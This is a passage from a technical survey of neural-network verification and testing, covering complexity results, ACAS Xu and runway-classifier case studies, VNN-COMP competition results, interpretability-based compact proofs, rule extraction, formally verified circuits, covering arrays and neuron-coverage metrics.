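Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to confirm, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Wurm's result that checking whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete describes the same difficulty, since a rule holds exactly when no counterexample exists.

Proving a rule over continuous inputs is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let 1 mean true and 0 mean false, and take the condition "a or b or not c". The unit relu(c − a − b) is 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. If the network has one such unit for every condition, the sum of the units is 0 exactly when all the conditions are true. To exclude fractions, the network adds relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is positive between 0 and 1 but zero at both ends. A verifier that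 was fast on every network could quickly check whether the total can reach 0, and would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

This applies to the worst case, and many individual networks are easy to verify. The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included 100 networks built from random puzzles with up to 100 variables, half with a solution and half without. Four of the 13 tools solved all 100.

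Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem is still NP-complete when no layer has more than four units. They also showed that a network of width four can imitate any computer program if its output repeatedly becomes its next input, as happens when a network controls a machine step by step. The network stores the program's memory in the digits of a few numbers.

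If there is no limit on the number of steps, it is therefore undecidable whether such a network ever reaches a forbidden region, so no verifier can answer correctly in every case. With a limit of T steps, the problem is NP-complete if T is written as a tally, with one mark per step. If T is written in binary, where a few dozen digits can represent billions of steps, the problem is NEXP-complete, which is provably harder. Bournez and colleagues conclude that verification gets harder with depth or the number of steps, not with width. This is a worst-case result, but it suggests that a controller running for a long time is harder to verify than a single decision.

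### Aircraft collision avoidance

The collision-avoidance rule quoted earlier, about a slow and distant intruder, comes from ACAS Xu, the field's best-known test problem. ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs describe the two aircraft, and the five outputs score the possible turn advisories. In 2017, Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules for these networks and checked them with the Reluplex solver. Albarghouthi gives an example of this kind of rule, that the aircraft should turn right if an intruder approaches from the left.

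According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. The standard version of the problem now applies four of the rules to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 questions. In 2026, three tools answered all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The rules hold in 139 cases and fail in the other 47. A tool named PyRAT proved that the rule holds in each of the first 46 questions, taking between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds per question. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, since most of the current tools use GPUs. A MathWorks tutorial for MATLAB users, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, now includes checking the networks as one step.

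Each of the 139 proofs covers a single decision. They do not prove that two aircraft will stay apart, because that depends on a sequence of decisions and on how the aircraft move between decisions.

In 2026 the organisers also added 50 questions about monotonicity in the ACAS Xu networks. Four tools found a counterexample to all 50.

### Objects on a runway

Image classifiers have far more inputs than ACAS Xu, which has five. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) checks a prototype Airbus network that classifies objects seen from an aircraft on the ground. Airbus had collected video on 400 flights over two years. The network takes greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels and classifies each as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. It has about 8,000 ReLU units and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly.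 Airbus did not intend this version for real use.

For each of the 1,145 images that the network classified correctly, they asked whether three kinds of change could alter the answer:

- **Noise:** every pixel may change independently by up to ε.
- **Brightness:** all pixels shift by the same amount, up to β.
- **Contrast:** each pixel's distance from a fixed grey level is multiplied by a number between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

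Verifiers normally accept only a separate range for each input. To express a brightness change, Elboher and colleagues gave the network a new first layer that adds one extra input, b, to every pixel. A solver can then treat b as an ordinary unknown between −β and β. If the pixels may also vary, the same layer covers noise and brightness together. A contrast change also uses one extra input, but this input multiplies fixed pixel values, so each image needs its own version of the network.

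Testing every combination of five noise levels and six brightness levels would take 30 checks per image. Many of these are unnecessary, because a network that is robust to a large change is also robust to every smaller one, and a counterexample for a small change is also a counterexample for a larger one. On a grid of noise and brightness levels, the boundary between "robust" and "not robust" therefore looks like a staircase, and the program only has to follow it. The program called the solver 13,231 times and deduced the other 59% of the answers. A binary search saved 62% of the calls.

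The checks were still slow. The time limit was more than six hours for a single question and 80 hours for each image, and the noise and brightness analysis of 48 images did not finish in that time.

The network was considerably more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce camera noise but cannot control the weather or the time of day. However, part of the difference follows from the definitions. A brightness shift of 0.1 changes every pixel by 0.1, so noise of size 0.1 includes it. The same is true of contrast, so no network could be more robust to noise than to brightness or contrast at equal settings.

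Each proof also covers only small changes to one test image. It does not apply to the 197 test images the network got wrong, or to a new photograph of a different vehicle.

### The verification competition

Verifiers are hard to compare using their developers' own experiments, because each team can choose networks that favour its tool. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has therefore compared tools on shared problems every year since 2020. In the 2025 and 2026 editions, the organisers ran the tools themselves, on machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones, which fewer participants had voted for. The benchmarks include ACAS Xu, image classifiers, power grids and malware detection.

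As described earlier, tools earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one and got nothing for "unknown". The best tool on each benchmark then received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with a thousand questions counted no more than one with twelve. From first to last, the tools ranked α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. NNV and nnenum swapped places under an alternative scoring method.

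α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, for the sixth year in a row. That edition had 13 tools and 3,373 questions in the regular track. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. PyRAT was third with 2,679 answers and NeuralSAT fourth with 2,637.

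The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on a selection of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Questions | Proved | Counterexample | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
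| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The organisers want problems that separate the tools, so these figures are not success rates for typical questions. For both sets of photographs with 100 or 200 classes, the proposers removed images that plain CROWN could verify. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which a strong search found a counterexample.

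A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much branching adds. It uses gradients to search for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither works. In the regular track it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but it completed only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Simple methods therefore find most of the errors in these benchmarks, and more elaborate methods are needed mainly to prove that no error exists.

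Guessing is risky because the penalty for one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. SobolBox estimates a network's range from well-spread sample points and may declare a rule proved without a real proof. On ACAS Xu, it gave 115 such verdicts and lost no points. On 21 questions about image generators, it scored −110 points, with 19 answers counted as correct and two as wrong.

The rules cannot catch every mistake, however. A tool named ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer rules hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. ACT may use a better method. But if some of its verdicts are wrong, the other tools were unlikely to find the counterexamples, because the proposers had removed the images for which one was easy to find.

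### What is within reach

The table shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN answered every question about a network with 138 million parameters but left more than a third unanswered for transformers with fewer than 80,000.

One reason is that the domain is small. Some of the rules for the 138-million-parameter network allow only one pixel to change, so the values of most of its units hardly change. A benchmark of image generators includes networks with up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 questions. With so few varying inputs, a verifier can divide their ranges directly.

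The type of network also affects how hard a rule is to prove. A transformer's attention layers multiply variable quantities together and apply functions that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their proposers had replaced one standard component to make verification easier. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign rules. Most of those rules were false, but the networks also contain a function that jumps from −1 to 1, which is hard to enclose tightly between straight lines.

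The sentence classifiers show how verifiers can prove something about language without handling a language model. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units then classifies the list. One of the two networks detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The proposers generated variants of each sentence with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contains the variants' lists of numbers. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording might fall outside it, because the language model is not part of the proof. Although the proposers had trained the networks to resist errors in these boxes, 662 of the 1,080 rules failed.

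The training method has a large effect for images too. Six classifiers were trained specifically to make robustness easier to prove. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network, and it settled 95% of the 60,000 cases. One of these networks classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and the verifier proved for 66.0% of the photographs that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel alters the correct answer. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Such proofs are possible for a majority of images only when the permitted change is barely visible, and training a network to allow them lowers its ordinary accuracy.

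Verifiers can also check rules other than robustness. One benchmark, for networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, includes monotonicity and conditions of the form "if the readings are in this range, the prediction must be in that one". Seven tools settled all 62 questions. The drone benchmark in the table tests whether a controller keeps the drone stable, so the verifier must treat the controller and a model of the drone's motion as one network. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team more than halved the running time on problems of this kind with a new technique that cuts away parts of a region that cannot contain a counterexample.

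A verifier can run out of memory on a wide network before it runs out of time. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 GB for its weights alone, and the verifier must also store the coefficients of its lines. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore compared two ways of splitting α,β-CROWN across two GPUs.

Dividing the calculation within each layer cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. However, avoiding constant communication between the GPUs required using intervals for some of the intermediate limits, which caused the errors of up to 792 described above. The limits were still correct, but for a deep network they would rarely be tight enough to prove anything.

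The alternative was to divide only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix, assembles the full matrix just before using it, then deletes the full copy. The resulting limits were bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% for wide networks. The method also works with branch and bound, and completed a proof for a large image classifier from the 2024 competition. In that proof, the adjustable slopes for each unit took up most of the memory, so verifying much larger networks will require dividing the slopes as well as the weights.

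## Using an explanation of the network to shorten the proof

A general-purpose verifier can check a network from its weights alone, even if the user doesn't know how the network solves its task. Knowing how can save most of the work, as it did for the Sudoku network, where a short counting argument covered every grid.

That was easy because a language model had written the weights according to a plan. A trained network comes with no such plan, so researchers have to reconstruct its method from the weights, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. They usually support their explanations with experiments on sampled inputs, but a few groups have turned such explanations into proofs.

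### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no ReLU layer, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

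An average below 100% means that at least some of the networks break the rule, so the proofs aim only to show that a network is right on at least a certain share of lists. Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of any transformer of this design, never gives a number above the transformer's true accuracy. The second is the calculation for one set of weights. The theorem is short, so the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation is a good measure of the proof's length. The longest proof runs the network on every list.

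Shorter proofs use the mechanism that Gross and colleagues found in the network's weights. The attention head combines contributions from the numbers in the list, weighting each number almost entirely by its size. The weight grows about 3.4-fold when the number increases by 1, so a number that is larger by 5 gets almost 500 times the weight. Each number's contribution mainly raises the score of that same number as the answer. The order of the list hardly matters.

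The first shortcut reduces every list to lists with at most three different numbers. Take a list with largest number M, last number q and two others, s and t, and ignore the order for now. The network prefers M to a wrong answer w if

A(M) + A(q) + A(s) + A(t) > 0

Here A(x) is the weight of x multiplied by the lead that x gives M over w, including a small direct effect of the last number. With M, w and q fixed, A(s) doesn't depend on t, or A(t) on s. Now suppose the network is right on the list M, s, s, q and on the list M, t, t, q. Then

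A(M) + A(q) + 2A(s) > 0 and A(M) + A(q) + 2A(t) > 0

The average of these two inequalities is the condition for the mixed list, so the network is right on that list too. There are only 87,360 ways to choose the largest number, the last number and a smaller third one. The order has a slight effect, so the proof assumes the worst order each time.

Still shorter proofs bound parts of the calculation separately instead of going through all these combinations, which has the same weakness as interval bounds. If one part contributes y and another −y, with y between 0 and 10, the sum is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by first moving the average effect of y from one part to the other, which gives the exact answer in this example. In the transformers, this doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of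 computation.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Parts bounded separately, averages moved first | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Parts bounded separately, averages not moved | 2 million | 34.9% |

The savings in computation grow with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 10⁴⁴ operations, while the three-number proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

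A random test would support a higher figure with far less effort, since 300 lists without an error are enough to claim 99% accuracy at the usual 95% confidence. But the proof is certain, apart from rounding errors, which Gross and colleagues left to later work. It also bounds the accuracy separately for each group of lists, so anyone who expects a different mix of lists can recalculate the guarantee, which a random test from the original mix doesn't allow.

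### Testing the explanation

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that the accuracy bound from a proof also measures how good its explanation of the network is. One group of proofs replaces the table of attention weights with a single simple pattern. These proofs were all equally long, but they guaranteed higher accuracy for networks whose actual tables were closer to that pattern.

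Compact proofs could help settle disagreements about how a model works. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that explained the same model with contradictory mechanisms, although both explanations looked valid. The paper compares several interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and finds compact proofs promising. Jaburi had contributed to one of the original proofs. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), later work on networks that learn group operations, such as modular addition, showed that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

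*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a ReLU layer. The paper's main network adds two numbers a and b and returns the remainder after division by 59. It represents numbers as angles, and its score for an answer c is roughly a sum of terms of the form cos(k(a + b − c)), where each k is a multiple of 2π/59. Each term is largest when c is the correct remainder. The only way earlier researchers had established what the ReLU layer contributes was by running it on every pair of numbers.

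Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral:

∫ relu(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. Each of the layer's 512 units works at one main value of k and supplies one value of φ, like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. After they separate out a simple linear part, the slope of the remaining curve never exceeds 2. At a distance d from the point where a rectangle meets the curve, the two can therefore differ by at most 2d. Adding up these limits gives a bound on the error that doesn't contain a, b or c, so one pass through the units covers every pair.

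For the four values of k in the main network, the proof limits the error to at most 48 to 70% of the integral's typical size. The actual error is 3 to 5%. Yip and colleagues put the bound without the explanation at 85%, so the explanation helps, but the bound is still more than ten times the actual error. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues found no short way to prove by how much. The bound also covers only this layer's approximation and doesn't prove that the network's answers are right.

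### Rules read from the hidden units

Explaining a whole network is often too ambitious. Rule extraction looks for individual statements of the form "if the input satisfies A, the output satisfies B", which a solver can then check. In *Prophecy* (2025), Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman describe a tool that takes A from the hidden units, since these often group inputs in a more useful way than raw pixels do. It works as follows:

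1. Run the network on many examples and record the units in one layer, either as exact values or as on and off.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the network's output from these records. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "unit 3 is on and unit 12 is off". If all the examples on a path have the same output, the path becomes a rule.
3. Measure on new examples how often each rule is right.
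4. For each class, take the rule that covers the most examples and draw a box around their inputs and their unit values. Ask the solver Marabou for a point in the box where the network picks another class.
5. If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, shrink the box and try again. The last attempt covers a single example, so it always succeeds but proves almost nothing.

For a network that reads handwritten digits, one rule for the digit 5 covered 4,332 training images, or 81% of those the network correctly read as 5. Marabou proved the rule in 15 seconds. This is a modest result because the rule concerns the network's last layer, which has ten units, apparently one for each digit. The rule requires a high value for the 5 unit and limits the values of the others, which is close to requiring that the network answer 5.

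A rule for the digit 2 used an earlier layer with 32 units. It had no exceptions in training but was right on only 94.7% of the new images it covered. Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits within the box and ran out of time on the remaining three. The attempt took 20 minutes.

Such rules can also divide a long proof in two. To prove that A implies B, one can look for a pattern in a middle layer, then prove that A leads to the pattern and that the pattern leads to B. Each proof involves only part of the network, and the second can be reused for other rules that end in B.

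Gopinath and colleagues also tried the first three steps on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. They looked for patterns that predict whether CLIP correctly tells cars from trucks. The main rule for correct answers was right on 67% of the new images it covered, a result they call promising. But judging by their figures, CLIP classified 100 test images correctly and 49 incorrectly, so a rule that always predicted "correct" would also have been right 67% of the time.

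### Do the rules hold, agree and cover everything?

Besides holding individually, extracted rules should be consistent, meaning that some network could obey them all, and exhaustive, meaning that they allow at most one output for every input. For example, "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the output is 1" contradict each other at x = 0 and don't restrict the output at x = 2. Rules that are all true of one network can't contradict each other, so a contradiction proves that the extraction went wrong.

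Wurm shows that both questions are co-NP-hard for if-then rules and ReLU networks, so they are at least as hard as checking whether a rule holds. Pure monotonicity rules are an easy exception. A network with a constant output obeys them all, so they are always consistent and never exhaustive.

Wurm also proves that no finite set of if-then rules can completely describe a ReLU network unless its output is constant. If the output varies, there is a small box of inputs where it varies and where each rule's condition is either always true or always false. One can then build a second network that moves points around within the box before applying the first network. Inside the box, it gives only outputs that the first network also gives there, so it obeys the same rules, but it is a different function.

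The theorem assumes that B refers only to the output, so it doesn't apply to rules that relate the output to the input. Such rules can describe a network completely, as "if x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is x₁ − x₂" and "if x₂ ≥ x₁, the output is x₂ − x₁" do for the example network from the beginning. The argument also doesn't apply to classifiers, whose output is one of a few labels.

### Circuits found by sampling and by proof

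Another way to simplify a network is to find a circuit, a small part responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers typically remove one component at a time by replacing its output with a fixed value such as zero, and leave it out if the remaining circuit still gives nearly the same results on sample inputs.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the sample with a proof. They place the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input and use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a fixed tolerance for any input near the examples. They remove a component only if the proof succeeds. The table compares the two methods on image networks, using 100 circuits for each.

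| Images | Sampled circuits that stay within the tolerance | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits stay within the tolerance, because the method rejects any that don't. Most of the sampled circuits match the network on the sample images but not on slightly altered versions. The proved circuits need only about one to three more components on average than the sampled ones, but sampling takes less than a second.

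The choice of zero as the replacement value is also arbitrary. Hadad and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which a circuit had to work for every combination of values that the removed components could produce on a set of inputs. Of the circuits found with zeros, 38 to 58% passed, depending on the type of image. Of those found with average values, 33 to 63% passed.

A circuit from which no single component can be removed isn't necessarily the smallest. Suppose a network combines several components by exclusive-or, and three of them compute x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit made of these three components computes x₂. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but it still works if both copies of x₁ are removed. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components never makes a working circuit fail, and they give conditions that guarantee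 that property.

A circuit proved to match the network's outputs within a tolerance could shorten later proofs, because the network gives the same class as the circuit wherever the circuit's margin is more than twice that tolerance. But finding the circuit requires many proofs about the full network, so this would save time only if people checked many rules on the same inputs.

### Small errors that add up

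The main objection to explanation-based proofs is that trained networks contain many small effects that no explanation covers, and a proof has to assume they all combine in the worst way. Suppose 100 unexplained terms can each change a score by up to 0.01. If their signs are random, the total change is typically at most about 0.1, but in the worst case it is 1. A network with a margin of 0.5 would then almost always be right, but the proof would fail.

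Simplifying parts of a network separately can also compound the error bounds. The attention table in the largest-number transformers is a product of several matrices, and replacing the whole product with a simple pattern causes little error. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting accuracy guarantee was worthless.

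*Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how this happens across layers. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in many layers of a model using one shared list of features. The paper gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, so that nobody has to write a new proof by hand for each model. If εₗ is the error after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + dₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and dₗ is the new error in that layer. If K is 2 in every layer, an error of 0.01 can grow to about 10 after ten layers, even without any new errors. For the small language models in the paper, the bound is informative for a single ReLU layer but not for the whole model.

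Gross and colleagues reply that a loose bound reveals a gap in the explanation, so better interpretability should lead to better proofs. Ladner and Althoff (2026) provide some evidence for this in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, which studies the simpler networks that researchers train to stand in for individual layers of a language model. For GPT-2, they bounded the difference between a layer and its stand-in over a set of inputs built from sentences with some words replaced by synonyms. Both the proven bound and the largest difference they could find rise in later layers. The stand-ins are therefore less accurate there, so the loose bounds aren't due only to the proof method.

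This reply holds only if a better explanation exists. Gross and colleagues themselves suspect that in many cases there is no short reason why the small errors don't build up. They suggest estimating the typical error instead of proving a limit on the worst one. That would give much tighter figures but lose the guarantee for rare inputs on which the errors add up.

Training for smaller errors is more practical. In a typical crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of total feature strength at a ReLU unit, and interactions with the other features loosen the bound. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that a training penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. Ladner and Althoff retrained a stand-in for one GPT-2 layer and reduced the proven difference by about 90%.

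Neither result yet gives a proof for a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff propose to check each layer separately and then show that all the outputs of one layer fall within the set of inputs checked for the next. At the layer they retrained, that set was still about five times too small. Even at that layer, they could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature stays among the strongest when words change. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced by a synonym.

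The objection doesn't apply when an explanation accounts for every weight exactly, as in the Sudoku network. Most complete explanations so far are of networks that someone built to a plan or trained to use few states. For ordinary trained networks, the best results are partial guarantees for small transformers and single layers.

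## Systematic tests that cover part of the input space

A complete check of a large trained network, such as a language model, is usually impractical, and testers can run only a tiny share of the possible inputs. They can still choose that share so that they know exactly what it covers. For example, they can describe each input by a few factors, such as the weather and time of day in a photograph, and test every combination of values for any two or three factors.

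### Covering arrays

Suppose a tester of a road-sign classifier wants to vary ten conditions, each present or absent, such as rain, darkness and a dirty lens. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give six tests that include every combination of any two conditions, where 1 means present:

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
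|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every condition is present in test A and in two of the other five tests, B to F. There are exactly ten ways to choose two tests from five, and each condition has a different pair. Any two conditions are present together in test A. Since their pairs differ, some test has the first condition without the second, and another has the second without the first. The two pairs include at most four of the tests B to F, so at least one test has neither condition.

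A table like this is a covering array. If it includes every combination of values of any t factors, it has strength t, so this one has strength 2. For yes-or-no factors, N tests can cover all pairs of up to

C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

factors, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Five tests are enough for only four factors, six are enough for ten, and 14 are enough for a thousand. Higher strengths need more tests. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, list the smallest known numbers for ten factors:

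| Every combination of | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 2 factors | 6 |
| 3 factors | 12 |
| 4 factors | 24 |
| 5 factors | 48 to 56 |
| 6 factors | 96 to 116 |
| all 10 factors | 1,024 |

Where the table gives a range, mathematicians had not yet found the exact minimum. If some combinations are impossible, such as heavy snow on a hot day, finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard.

The tests are guaranteed to include every combination of values of any t factors at least once. If the system fails whenever two conditions occur together, whatever the other eight are, at least one of the six tests will trigger the failure. The tests may miss failures that depend on three conditions. In the array above, no test has conditions 1 and 2 present and condition 3 absent. A classifier that fails only in that case fails on 128 of the 1,024 combinations, or 12.5%, but passes all six tests. Six combinations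 drawn at random would have a 55% chance of catching the failure.

Pairwise tests work well on ordinary software because most faults there involve few factors. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses of fault reports in which pairwise tests could detect over 70% of faults and three-way tests about 90%. *Our Research Program*, from the US standards institute NIST, draws on thousands of reports collected there and states that all or nearly all software failures involve at most six variables.

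It is less clear that this applies to neural networks. A unit typically adds up many inputs, so ten small disturbances can together cause an error that no two or three of them would. Photographs with the same ten conditions can also differ, and a classifier may recognise one sign in rain and darkness but misread another in the same conditions. Testing every pair of conditions is therefore guaranteed to find only the failures that occur on every photograph with that pair.

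### Blurred photographs and mistyped questions

Measuring how much a partial set of tests misses requires running the complete set too. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test* for four open models that answer questions about photographs. Starting from 1,500 questions, they altered each photograph in five ways, such as blur and brightness, and each question in five ways, such as typing errors and random capitals. They applied each alteration at four strengths, which gave 20 versions of each photograph and 20 of each question, or 400 combinations for each original question.

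The two best models, Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion), answered 540 and 658 questions correctly, respectively, both in the original form and under all 40 single changes. The table shows how many of the questions that passed a given set of tests failed on at least one of the 400 combinations.

| Tests passed | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Original and all single changes | 28.70% | 25.84% |
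| Also the 25 combinations at full strength | 14.06% | 11.43% |
| Also the 75 other combinations of equal strength | 8.11% | 7.05% |

Across all the combinations tried, the average failure rate was only about 0.5% on the 540 questions and 0.4% on the 658, but the failures were spread over more than a quarter of the questions. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the photograph was slightly blurred and when some letters in the question looked like a scanning error, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made together. It passed all 25 full-strength combinations on that question and failed on only four of the 400.

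Wan and Wang also compared ways to choose 25 combinations per question. The figures are the share of vulnerable questions that each method found.

| Choice of 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays, average of 64 | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations on which other models had failed most | 80% | 80% |

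Covering arrays did better than chance, but even the best of the 64 arrays did worse than simply starting with the strongest changes. Part of the reason is that the arrays treated the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength as four separate factors. In 25 tests, each kind of image change is paired with each kind of text change only once, at one of 16 possible combinations of strengths. If the arrays had instead used two factors, the version of the photograph and the version of the question, covering every pair would have required all 400 tests, so a pairwise guarantee means little unless the tester states the factors.

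The failures seem to be real. When Wan and Wang repeated them, about 90% occurred again, and a manual review of 71 fragile cases supported 57. However, the method that found 80% requires somebody to first run a large library of combinations on other models, so it suits developers who test successive versions of a model.

A tester can also try to predict the results of combinations without running them. If a classifier is right on 90% of images with one change, 80% with another and 70% with a third, and the changes act independently, it should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% with all three. Real changes often interact, so Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, trained a second model on tests with one or two changes to predict the results with three or four. The overall error was below 7%, with 60 to 80% fewer runs of the network. But this method only estimates average accuracy,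 and M3-Test shows that many questions can be vulnerable even when the average is good.

### Neuron coverage

Testers can also choose tests by looking inside the network. Software developers often measure which lines of a program their tests have run, since a line that never ran could contain an undetected mistake. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network because almost every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. In its experiments, ten inputs were enough to run 100% of the code, but neuron coverage stayed below 34%.

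A unit that has been active once can still contribute to an error on another input. For example, in the exclusive-or network with the added spike, each of the five ReLU units outputs at least 0.5 on at least one of the tests (0, 1) and (1, 0), so neuron coverage is 100% for any threshold below 0.5. The network outputs 1 on both tests, which the rule allows, but it outputs 2.6 at (0.4, 1).

Researchers have proposed finer criteria. DeepGauge, for example, divides each unit's range of values into sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. Most of these methods assume that higher coverage finds more errors, and several experiments have cast doubt on that:

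- *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its main finding in the title.
- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with the number of faults that sets of test images revealed. For one of the criteria, higher coverage went with more faults in only three of 30 configurations.
- *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that coverage-driven methods are less effective than methods that use the network's gradients to search for errors.
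- *D-Score* (2023) summarises earlier work in which higher coverage went with fewer detected defects and less natural test inputs.

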